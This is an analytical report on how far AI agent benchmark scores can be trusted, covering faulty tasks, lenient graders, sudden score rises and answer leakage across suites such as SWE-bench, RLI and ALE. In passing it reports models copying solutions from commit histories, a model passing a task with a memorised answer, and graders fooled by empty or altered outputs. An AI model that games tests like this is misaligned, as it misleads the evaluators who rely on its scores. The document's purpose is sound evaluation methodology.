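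The best available setup is the right one for finding out whether a model can do a task at all. Someone planning for the next few years may care more about what a model can do with that setup than about today's products, because a good private harness can soon become a commercial one. But it is hard to know when to stop improving the setup, since a developer can always add another tool or another round of criticism, and a harness built around one suite's tasks may do part of the work for the model. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code in a third harness, ARC Prize described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people ARC Prize had tested did not have such tools.

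For a suite meant to inform employers or clients, the most useful headline score comes from a setup they could buy or copy, and is published with the setup's cost. RLI's July setup roughly fits. It uses commercial agents with a few additions, and Fable 5's limit of $150 per project is a quarter of the $600 that the original clients paid on average. But a client would also pay for the failures. If every project used its full budget, each acceptable deliverable would cost about $950 from Fable 5 and about $600 from Opus 4.8. The actual costs are lower because many projects finish below the limit, but they don't include the time someone needs to check which deliverables are acceptable.

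## How many tasks could nobody pass, and how often is the grader wrong?

Some tasks are impossible to pass, however good the agent's setup, because they omit a fact that the answer depends on or because their grader rejects correct work. Each one lowers the highest score an agent can get on the suite. Graders can also accept bad work, which raises scores. These errors don't simply cancel out, because impossible tasks distort high scores most and lenient grading distorts low scores most.

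### How a task becomes impossible

Many of the best-documented faults come from coding tests, where anyone can read the grading code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model fixes a reported problem in an open-source Python project. The model passes if its fix passes hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in which the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working fix fails if it has no function with that name. In another task, the description covers one bug, but the tests also check for fixes to two others.

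*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by whether they lie in the instructions, the environment or the evaluation. Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, has examples of the first two. In one task, the agent must let outside programs send keystrokes to an emulated Windows 3.11 machine, but the test looks for the connection at an exact file path that the instructions don't give. Another task relied on a live YouTube video, which the maintainers proposed bundling with the task.

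Wrong reference answers are evaluation faults. A question in MMMU-Pro, an image-based exam, shows a fresco by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building it was made for. The answer key says a royal palace, but he painted it for a convent in Florence, so a model that recognises the work loses the mark. A grader can also apply a correct answer too literally. Stanford University (2025) reports that one benchmark marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong because its reference answer was "$5".

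Professional suites have similar problems. *WorkGenesis* (2026) reports that two of the investment banking worlds in APEX-Agents rely on live data feeds, and that Artificial Analysis leaves them out of its version. This cuts the number of tasks from 480 to 452. Even if no agent could do any of the 28 excluded tasks, removing them would have raised Gemini 3 Flash's launch score only from 24.0% to 25.5%.

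### What the audits found

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

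OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, including 731 public ones. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July 2026, after the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken.

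Other audits of the same suite produced lower figures.

| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | What it counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents with a researcher | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken tasks | 34.1% |
| Post on the forum LessWrong | Unsolvable tasks | 15–24% |
| Wang and colleagues | Tasks with a major fault | 11.6% |

The estimates differ partly because their definitions do. OpenAI's "broken" tasks include those with tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass, whereas the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* counts only tasks that can't be solved. The methods also differ. The figure from Wang and colleagues comes from an audit that read the task materials but not the agents' attempts. On eight benchmarks that they audited both ways, reading the attempts raised the share of tasks with major faults by 8.5 percentage points on average.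 OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is therefore reasonable for the share of tasks that are faulty but too high for the share that are impossible.

In by far the broadest audit, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They told it to consider whether most of five experienced developers, given only the prompt, could produce a solution that the grader would accept. It found a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Maths and coding had the lowest rates of major faults, at 13.2% and 14.1%. The rate was 38.4% for professional work, a group of eight benchmarks that includes GDPval. It found a major fault in 80 (36%) of GDPval's 220 public tasks.

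That doesn't mean nobody could do a third of GDPval. Human reviewers checked 56 major faults from 12 leading benchmarks, including GDPval, and fully agreed with 73% of them, or 91% counting partial agreement. The auditor also misses faults, and fully identified 14 of the 21 that the Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers had found independently. The prompt-only standard also suits coding better than professional work, where finding out what the client needs can be part of the job. Because GDPval's experts compare two deliverables, an agent can win on a task with a vague brief, so a fault there is more likely to make the comparison unreliable than to make winning impossible.

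### Correcting a score for impossible tasks

If a share *b* of a suite's tasks is impossible, an agent that scores *s* on the whole suite scores *s* ÷ (1 − *b*) on the rest. The table uses *b* = 30%.

| Reported score | Score on passable tasks | Share of failures on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 31% |
| 12% | 17% | 34% |
| 40% | 57% | 50% |
| 60% | 86% | 75% |

If an agent's reported score is 12%, impossible tasks account for a third of its failures, but removing them raises the score by only five points, and the agent still fails five out of six possible tasks. If the reported score is 60%, impossible tasks account for most of the failures, and removing them brings the score near the top of the scale. Faulty tasks can therefore explain why progress stalls at 65%, but not why agents score 4% when a suite is released.

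The formula fails if models can pass the "impossible" tasks. Applied to the top score on SWE-Bench Pro, it gives 80.3 ÷ 0.7, or 115%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of those. Lax tests explain some of these passes. A model may also have memorized the answer from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software.

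When the faulty tasks are known, it is better to remove them and recalculate the scores, as Wang and colleagues did for Terminal-Bench 2. Removing the tasks with major faults raised the score of the leading agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, from 82.2% to 87.7%, and that of a lower-ranked agent, IndusAGI with GPT-5.3-Codex, from 69.1% to 78.5%. Codex's smaller gain means it had passed more of the removed tasks. If both agents had failed all of them, both scores would have risen by the same proportion, and Codex, which started higher, would have gained more percentage points.

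Also removing tasks with minor faults moved one agent from seventh place to second. This audit used the agents' recorded attempts, so it might have flagged tasks only because agents had failed them. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that agents had passed a fair share of the flagged tasks.

### Why filtering collects faulty tasks

Keeping only the tasks a model fails raises the share of impossible tasks, because a model always fails an impossible task but only sometimes fails a sound one. Suppose 5% of a pool is impossible and a model passes 80% of the sound tasks. The model fails all the impossible tasks, which are 5% of the pool, and a fifth of the sound ones, which are another 19%. Impossible tasks then make up 5 ÷ 24, or 21%, of the tasks it fails.

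The better the model, the larger the share of its failures that come from impossible tasks. Impossible tasks would make up 6% of failures for a model that passed 20% of the sound tasks, and 51% for one that passed 95%. A developer who keeps filtering with the latest models will therefore need more careful review each year to keep the suite equally sound.

The SWE-bench Verified audit found faults in 59.4% of the tasks that o3 often failed. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the fault rate for the whole set would be only 16.4%.

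Filtering out questions that models could answer probably also raised the share of faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Wang and colleagues' auditor found major faults in 137 of the 500 questions it checked (27.4%), compared with 5 of 198 (2.5%) in GPQA Diamond, another set of difficult science questions. About 19% of all submission attempts for Humanity's Last Exam got past the models used as a filter. If faulty questions always got past, a fault rate of about 5% among the attempts would be enough to produce 27% among the questions that survived. The expert review that followed presumably removed some of the faults, so the original rate may have been higher.

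A flagged question may still have a correct reference answer. Across the science benchmarks, 69% of the faults were in the instructions, such as an ambiguous question, and a little over a quarter were in the evaluation, such as a wrong reference answer.

Developers can look for hard tasks without favouring faulty ones. For *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a suite of questions about spreadsheets, experts each started from a workflow in which leading models had failed them. They then wrote a new request, input file and rubric, and every task went through three rounds of review. A mistake in the new request doesn't make the task more likely to enter the suite, as it would if models had to fail the finished task for it to be included.

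Another safeguard is to show that someone can pass. For *APEX-Accounting* (2026), experts wrote a reference response to each task that scores 100% on its rubric. This rules out contradictory criteria, but it doesn't prove that another expert could work out what the rubric requires. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has a reference solution for every task, even the one that needs `get_annotation`. A stronger check is to have a second expert attempt the task with only the brief and input files.

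ALE's checks partly address these problems. Sun and colleagues had engineers do trial runs, and a committee of experts checked whether the reference output was correct, whether the scoring limits were reasonable and whether the agent had enough context. Careful rubric writing can evidently work. *Claw-Eval* (2026) had two people audit the rubric for each task in a sample, and they found the vast majority adequate, though an outside audit would be more convincing.

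### Graders that accept bad work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they judged results, and seven in how they set up tasks. In τ-bench's airline tasks, for example, an agent handles customers' requests and should refuse some of them, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Doing nothing counted as a correct refusal, so an agent that returned an empty response scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them.

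Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, found a similar problem in APEX-SWE, a software engineering suite. Two of them independently examined the tests for all 25 public integration tasks, and in 13 tasks a deliverable with wrong data could pass every test. One task asks the agent to upload a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the list. Three scripts that altered the data passed all six tests, and adding one more check made them fail. The audit does not show how often agents have submitted such work.

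Agents can also look up the answer instead of doing the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

Grading errors can badly distort a low score. Suppose an agent does acceptable work on 5% of tasks. A grader that wrongly rejects a tenth of good work would lower its score to 4.5%, while one that wrongly accepts a tenth of bad work would raise it to 14.5%, because 95% of the agent's work is bad. For an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks, the same errors would give scores of 81% and 91%. A suite with very low scores therefore needs a grader that almost never passes bad work.

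### An AI judge on freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety found this hard when it built an AI judge for RLI. The judge, an agent based on a leading model, opened the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned one threshold so that the judge's acceptance rate roughly matched human graders' on four earlier models, 3.3% overall. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

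| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At these rates, people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables and the judge accepted 43. If people were right, the judge passed at least 28 of the 225 bad deliverables, or 12%. For Opus 4.8, the figure is at least 11%. The judge accepted only about 3% of the earlier models' deliverables, so it can't have passed much more than 3% of their bad ones. The tuning evidently didn't carry over to newer models.

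The Center's explanation is that judging an RLI deliverable requires skill with professional software, and the agents doing the projects are weak in that skill too. A judge without it could easily miss a substitution like GPT-5.5's bathroom picture. Newer models may also fail in less obvious ways, so a threshold that rejected older models' crude failures would let these subtler ones through.

The judge was much better at ranking models. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with people's, where 1 means the same order. A developer could therefore use the judge to help find out whether a new model is better than the last one, but shouldn't read its percentages as automation rates.

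Other AI judges may be less lenient than this one. Most judging in APEX-Agents is much easier, because it involves checking a short written reply against a few specific criteria. The Center notes that on GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. But a grader that often agrees with experts can still be biased if most of its disagreements are in the same direction.

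Human evaluators also make mistakes, but a majority vote removes many of them. If each of three evaluators wrongly accepted 5% of bad deliverables, independently of the others, the majority would accept 0.7%, or fewer than two projects out of 240. Evaluators may share blind spots, though, because they all use the same web viewer and have the same 20 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every AI deliverable that evaluators had passed, because their estimate of cost savings was sensitive to wrong acceptances. Rechecking takes little work when so few deliverables pass.

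### What people's results reveal about the ceiling

The highest attainable score depends on how reliably graders recognise good work. If a single grader rejected 10% of flawless deliverables, a perfect worker would score 90%. A majority vote of three such graders, with independent errors, would raise that score to about 97%. Agreement between graders can help estimate these errors, but only if the graders see enough good work.

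In RLI's launch figures, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a deliverable was acceptable. This is very weak evidence that they would recognise good work, because two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the deliverables would agree 94.2% of the time, almost always on rejections. The evaluators also agreed on 56.9% of comparisons between two AI deliverables, compared with 33% by chance, which is better evidence that they apply similar standards. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptability to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

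A human baseline tests the brief, the files and the grader together. For the baseline in *AgenticVBench* (2026), a suite of 100 video post-production tasks, trained editors did a subset with the same mix of difficulty and task types as the full suite. They had the same source material, brief and scoring rules as the agents. *AgenticVBench* treats the editors' score as a reference, not an upper bound, because people also make mistakes.

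If the grading is sound, any task that someone passes is passable. Suppose three editors each pass 60% of the tasks, and 85% of the tasks are passed by at least one editor. The highest possible score is at least 85%, and the 15% that all three failed are the first tasks to check for faults.

The five professional suites offer different evidence of this kind:

- **GDPval** includes a professional's work in every comparison and reports how often experts agree.
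- **RLI** reports agreement between evaluators but has no independent human baseline.
- **APEX-Agents** had other experts attempt 96 of its 480 tasks, which tests the briefs in a way that the authors' own answers can't.
- **AA-Briefcase** has a headline rating that doesn't compare models with people.
- **ALE** has experts' reference outputs, but its main results list only agents.

A human baseline would be especially useful for ALE's hardest tier, because tasks that most agents never pass are more likely than others to be faulty. If experts passed most of these tasks without having seen the reference outputs, the agents' near-zero scores would be strong evidence of a real gap in ability.

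## How long do low launch scores last, and why can they rise suddenly?

RLI's best automation rate stayed below 5% for about eight months after launch, then reached 41.3% within the next five months. Scores on other suites have risen as fast, and a few have hardly moved. A published history usually lists the best score at each date, so a rise can come from a new harness, a revised set of tasks or a different grader as well as from a better model.

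### RLI from October 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best of the six launch agents | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, new setup | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% | About 99 |

Scores seemed to plateau in the months after launch. The Center for AI Safety's published results for this period include 3 projects for Gemini 3 Pro, 6 for GPT-5.2 and 7 for the commercial agent Manus 1.6 Max. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, from June 2026, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who contributed to RLI, described the scores as still very low and said, "I wouldn’t expect to see a rapid jump." The top score nearly quadrupled in the next month's results.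 Sehwag described the published scores correctly, but the leading one was at least four months old, and Fable 5 came out that same June. A leaderboard that relies on human graders can look flat because nobody has graded the latest models yet.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's July result as 16.1%. It says evaluators could grade only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, so 16.1% works out to 35 passes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center's page now gives 15.8%, which fits 38 passes out of 240 but no whole number out of 218. Evaluators apparently graded the missing projects later and accepted three of them, so 15.8% is the better figure.

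Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the November result of 41.3% without saying who graded it, and refers readers to the model's system card for its methods. An AI judge could have inflated the score, since the Center's AI judge more than doubled the scores of newer models. But inflation on that scale looks unlikely, provided that the same graders assessed Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The same table lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9%, slightly above the 15.8% that human evaluators gave Fable 5. If a lenient judge had doubled 5.1's score, its true rate would be about 9%, far below Fable 5's.

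*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the RLI result alone establishes that the model can handle previously impossible tasks, but the totals don't show how many projects it was the first to complete. Fable 5.2 passed about 99 projects, compared with 51 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50 for GPT-6 Astra. It therefore completed at least 48 that Opus 5.5 had failed, but Astra or an older model might have completed some of those. A list of the projects each agent passed would show how many were new.

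### Rises on other suites

No model had reached 20% on Vibe Code Bench, a coding suite, by the end of 2025. Six months later, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reported a score of 90.35%. Scores on OSWorld, which tests agents on short desktop tasks, rose more slowly. In *Import AI 464*, Clark puts the best scores at about 30% in July 2025 and about 75% in June 2026.

Scores on Zapier's AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, doubled in a few months. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Claude Opus 5 led with 26.2% in summer 2026, and by November an Anthropic table showed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. In late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on version 1.1 of APEX-Agents, with 75.5%.

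| Suite | Earlier best score | Later best score | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) | Nothing known |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% (early 2025), 38.3% (January 2026) | 74.2% (November 2026) | The latest score allows tools |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (January 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026) | New version of the suite |
| OSWorld | About 30% (July 2025) | About 75% (June 2026) | Nothing known |
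| Vibe Code Bench | Under 20% (end of 2025) | 90.35% (June 2026) | Nothing known |
| AutomationBench | 26.2% (summer 2026) | 53.9% (November 2026) | Different source for each score |
| ARC-AGI-3, official scores | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026 model) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 model) | Standard harness, so the rise excludes the adapter |

The changes in the last column make some of these rises hard to interpret. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model with tools can search the web and run calculations, so part of the increase from 38.3% to 74.2% may come from the tools. The rise of more than 50 points on APEX-Agents spans two versions of the suite. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.8% and its September successor, Opus 5.5, scored 73.5%, each with a margin of error of about five points.

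Benchmark developers often respond to rising scores by releasing a harder version. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at launch, with a full-pass rate of 20.6% and a mean score of 54.8%. Clark predicted that scores would climb as they had before. In November, Anthropic reported a mean score of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on part of version 2.1. Since the launch mean was more than twice the full-pass rate, the share of tasks that Fable 5.2 fully passed could be well below 89%.

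The host of Epoch AI's podcast says in one episode that most benchmarks now saturate within months, and very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the institute's benchmarking team, gives GPQA as an example of a durable benchmark. Its designers wrote the science questions in 2023, before today's reasoning models, and had experts test one another's questions. Burnham says it saturated in the winter of 2025, two years later.

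Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, says models had mastered many of the early tasks in MirrorCode before its release, even though he meant the tasks to be very hard. Each task asks an agent to rebuild an existing program using its documentation and a copy it can run, without access to the source code. One of the mastered tasks was to rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines that turns formatted text into web pages, which he guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks. He now finds it hard to predict whether even the largest tasks, of around 100,000 lines, will remain difficult for models.

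MirrorCode's tasks are unusually precise because an agent can compare its program's output with the original's as often as needed. This lets the agent measure its progress and keep making corrections over many rounds. Designers of professional suites usually hide the reference answer, which is one reason scores on those suites may climb more slowly than scores on coding tests.

### Scores that have hardly moved

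The hardest tier of ALE gives the clearest case of a score stuck near zero. The results of Sun and colleagues cover several generations of Anthropic's models in the same harness, Claude Code:

| Model | Near-Term full-pass rate | Last-Exam full-pass rate | Last-Exam mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.9% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% |

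Scores on the easiest tier rose with each model, but scores on the hardest did not, even with partial credit. Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many RLI projects as Opus 4.8 but had the same mean score on Last-Exam. Sun and colleagues tested these models before the autumn releases, so the table can't show whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra does better on the hardest tier.

Scores can also stall at higher levels. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the rubric's criteria, up from 61.5% for Fable 5.1, while on RLI it scored 23 points higher than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2's Elo rating on AA-Briefcase was 1,785, slightly below Opus 5.5's 1,800.

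Suites whose scores rise quickly probably get more public attention. Companies announce the suites on which a new model did well, and newsletters have little to report about a score that stays at zero. To estimate fairly how long low scores last, researchers would need to fix a list of suites in advance and include every later result for each one.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

A score can stay low for a long time and then climb quickly even if models improve at a constant pace. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, explains this with a simple curve. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale, and relates them as follows:

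pass rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by *e*, or about 2.7. The effect on the pass rate depends on the starting point:

| Ability minus difficulty | Pass rate | Points gained from one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 3 |
| −3 | 5% | 7 |
| −2 | 12% | 15 |
| −1 | 27% | 23 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 1 | 73% | 15 |
| 2 | 88% | 7 |

A model whose ability is four units below the tasks' difficulty gains only three percentage points from one unit of improvement. The same improvement adds 23 points when the model starts one unit below. Scores near zero therefore understate progress, which is called a floor effect. Scores on a saturated suite also understate it, because the curve flattens again near 100%.

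Running the formula backwards converts RLI's scores into units, assuming all its projects are equally difficult. The best agent was 3.7 units below the projects' difficulty at launch, 3.1 in February, 1.7 in July and 0.4 in November. The score rose by 25 points from July to November, more than twice the 12 points it gained from February to July, but the later gain was slightly smaller in units, at 1.3 compared with 1.5. Most of the apparent acceleration after July therefore comes from the shape of the curve.

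Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, so the total score is an average of many curves and rises less steeply than any one of them. It rises fastest while models are passing the difficulty level where most tasks lie. ALE's tiers are consistent with this. Between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, the full-pass rate on the easiest tier rose by 0.7 units. The same gain would raise an agent's true pass rate on the hardest tier from 1% to 2%, an increase of less than half a task out of 38.

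### What a handful of passes can show

Early RLI scores may have been less flat than they looked, because they rested on so few passed projects. If the 240 projects are a random sample of similar work, six passes give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 5% for the true pass rate.

| RLI result | Passes out of 240 | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 | 1–5% |
| February 2026 | 10 | 2–7% |
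| July 2026 | 38 | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | 99 | 35–48% |

The intervals for October and February overlap almost completely. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the true rate could have fallen by more than a third, or more than quadrupled. In June, an observer could tell from the scores that models still failed nearly all the projects, but not whether they were improving. The later rises are far too large to be due to chance.

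Choosing the best of several agents also distorts the launch score. If all six launch agents had the same true pass rate of 1.7%, or four projects each, the best of them would still pass between six and seven on average, by chance. RLI's launch score of six passes therefore doesn't show that the leading agent was better than the rest, and it may slightly overstate what agents could do at the time. This bias gets smaller relative to the score as scores rise.

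It is just as easy to read too much into a score of zero. An agent with a true pass rate of 7.6% would fail all 38 Last-Exam tasks one time in twenty, so a zero is compatible with any rate up to about 8%. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives roughly this limit. The few agents that passed a single task scored 2.6%, with an interval from about 0.5% to 13%, which doesn't separate them from the agents that passed none. Real progress could also go unnoticed, because a new model that raised the true rate from 2.5% to 5% would still have a 14% chance of scoring zero.

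Extending a straight line through RLI's October and February scores gives a forecast of about 8% for November 2026, and extending the logistic curve through the same scores gives about 12%. Both forecasts are far too low. The two scores could not have supported a precise forecast anyway, because an interval for the gain between them runs from a loss of 0.5 units to a gain of 1.6.

### When tasks need several skills at once

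The logistic model assumes a single ability that helps with every task. Professional projects often need separate skills, and weakness in one can make the whole deliverable fail. Sehwag names three requirements for an RLI agent: understanding the brief, completing every part and assembling the parts into a coherent whole. If an agent has a 29% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it finishes about 2.4% of projects. At 54% it finishes 16%, and at 75% it finishes 42%. These rates are close to RLI's scores in October, July and November, though nobody has measured the three requirements separately.

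Uneven skills produce sharper jumps. Suppose a floor plan requires an agent to calculate the dimensions, which it does correctly 90% of the time, and to notice errors in its own drawing, which it does 10% of the time. It then delivers a good plan 9% of the time. Raising the first rate to 99% lifts this only to about 10%, but raising the second to 50% lifts it to 45%. The score could therefore barely move during months of improvement in the stronger skill, then jump when a single release improved the weaker one.

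Anthropic's own comparison suggests that something like this happened in November. The table shows the change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 on six suites. The last column converts each pair of scores into the logistic model's units, though the conversion is only approximate for suites that give partial credit.

| Suite | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain in points | Gain in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
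| Chartography (reading charts) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 28.6 | 1.2 |
| RLI | 17.9% | 41.3% | 23.4 | 1.2 |
| AutomationBench | 31.4% | 51.4% | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (partial credit) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| AA-Briefcase (rubric) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 4.6 | 0.2 |

If every suite measured the same ability equally sharply, the last column would have the same value in every row, but the values range from 0.2 to 1.2. The curve therefore can't explain why RLI moved so much more than AA-Briefcase, even after allowing for their different starting points.

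Better vision is a plausible cause. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the areas that improved, and chart-reading scores rose as much as RLI scores did. Agents have to inspect far more drawings, 3D models and videos on RLI than on AA-Briefcase. Breaking down RLI scores by project type would test this explanation. If vision is the main cause, scores should have risen much more on architecture and 3D design projects than on audio projects. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 is better than earlier models at verifying its own work and coordinating teams of subagents, and either change could help with long projects of any type.

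Faulty tasks and lenient graders also make scores deviate from the logistic curve at its ends. A forecast that ignores the highest attainable score will predict further gains even after the model has passed nearly every task that can be passed.

### Four explanations for a fast rise

Models may have become better at work in general. The harness may have improved, as it did on RLI before July. Developers may have trained their models on similar tasks, or answers may have leaked into the training data or onto websites that an agent can search. These causes can all contribute to the same rise, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to use the model, because a general improvement will also help with tasks nobody has tested and a leaked answer will not.

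An agent can make a real improvement without gaining knowledge. If it stops breaking down halfway through tasks, it will score higher even on problems it already knew how to solve. In *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, Sobel (2026) compares the two models on 26 coding tasks for the data company Snorkel AI. The single-attempt pass rate rose from 53% to 71%, and "mid-run terminal failures" nearly vanished. With only 26 tasks, the size of the gain is uncertain.

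Training on similar tasks is harder to classify. Sun and colleagues argue that progress in a field speeds up once it has a widely used test with checkable answers, and that practical use often follows. On this view, it is good for a suite to attract training effort. The objection is that scores then rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. A model that has practised on thousands of simulated banking tasks may do well on a banking suite and still struggle with a bank's own files. Both views can be right, because practice may teach useful skills as well as habits that help only on the test.

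The four causes predict different results when testers change one thing at a time:

| Main cause of the rise | Old model in the new harness | New tasks of the same kind | Different kinds of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Little change | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Better harness | Score rises too | Gain remains | Gain remains if the harness suits the work |
| Training on similar tasks | Little change | Most of the gain remains | Much of the gain disappears |
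| Leaked answers | Little change | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |

Leaked answers probably don't explain the November jump on RLI, because 230 of the 240 projects are private. Some of the projects came from the web, though, and every test of a commercial model sends the briefs to a company's servers. Training on similar design work could account for some of the jump. But Fable 5.2 also improved on tasks far from freelancing. Its score on RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, and Anthropic says the robotics gains extend to tasks it never explicitly trained the model on. Gains that broad suggest a general improvement, at least in vision.

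Humanity's Last Exam is more exposed to leakage because its questions have been public since early 2025 and the latest scores come from models with tools. The AI audit flagged roughly 27% of the questions as seriously faulty. If nobody could answer those, the highest possible score would be about 73%, slightly below Fable 5.2's 74.2%, so models must be getting some of them marked correct. Many of the flagged questions may be ambiguous but still answerable. Or models may have learned the answers in the key, which would be a sign of leakage.

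### Testing with new questions

Mercor ran the most direct comparison of old and new tasks. It wrote new questions for BrowseComp, a public test of how well models find obscure information online, and published scores on both the original and extended versions.

| Model | Original BrowseComp | Mercor's extended version | Drop in points | Drop in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% | 13.6 | 0.9 |
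| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% | 37.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% | 36.1 | 1.7 |

Harder questions alone could explain the drops for four of the five models, which fell by similar amounts when measured in units. Harder questions would lower every score, and the logistic curve predicts that weaker models would lose more points, so the fact that DeepSeek's model lost the most points isn't strong evidence of leaked answers. Sonnet 5.5 is the exception, either because it relied less on leaked answers or because the new questions happened to suit it.

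The comparison can't rule out leaks that helped all the models equally, because they would produce the same pattern. Testers could find out by giving both sets of questions to people, or to models trained before the original questions appeared. Leaked answers can't have raised either group's scores on the original questions, so any drop on the new ones would measure the difference in difficulty. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public tests overstate what models can do.

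Mercor's own suites provide a second, weaker check on whether leaked answers explain the recent progress. Mercor links to public data for APEX-Agents but not for APEX-Accounting, so if leaks were the main cause, scores should have risen much more on APEX-Agents. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the score rose by 7.7 points on APEX-Agents version 1.1 and by 7.3 points on APEX-Accounting. Each score has a margin of error of four to five points, so leaks could still have had a moderate effect. Both gains could also come from training on similar office tasks.

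ALE's design allows a better test over time. Sun and colleagues found that its public tasks were representative of the full pool at release. They plan to move private tasks into the public set periodically and retire old ones. If an agent later scores higher on the 150 public tasks than on the 1,017 finished private ones, the gap will be an estimate of how much it has gained from leaked answers or from practice on those particular tasks. With 150 public tasks, a gap of less than about eight points could be due to chance.

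## What does a low score say about the work AI can do outside the test?

People often quote a low score to make a point about jobs. The organisations that build and review these suites have interpreted low scores in three ways.

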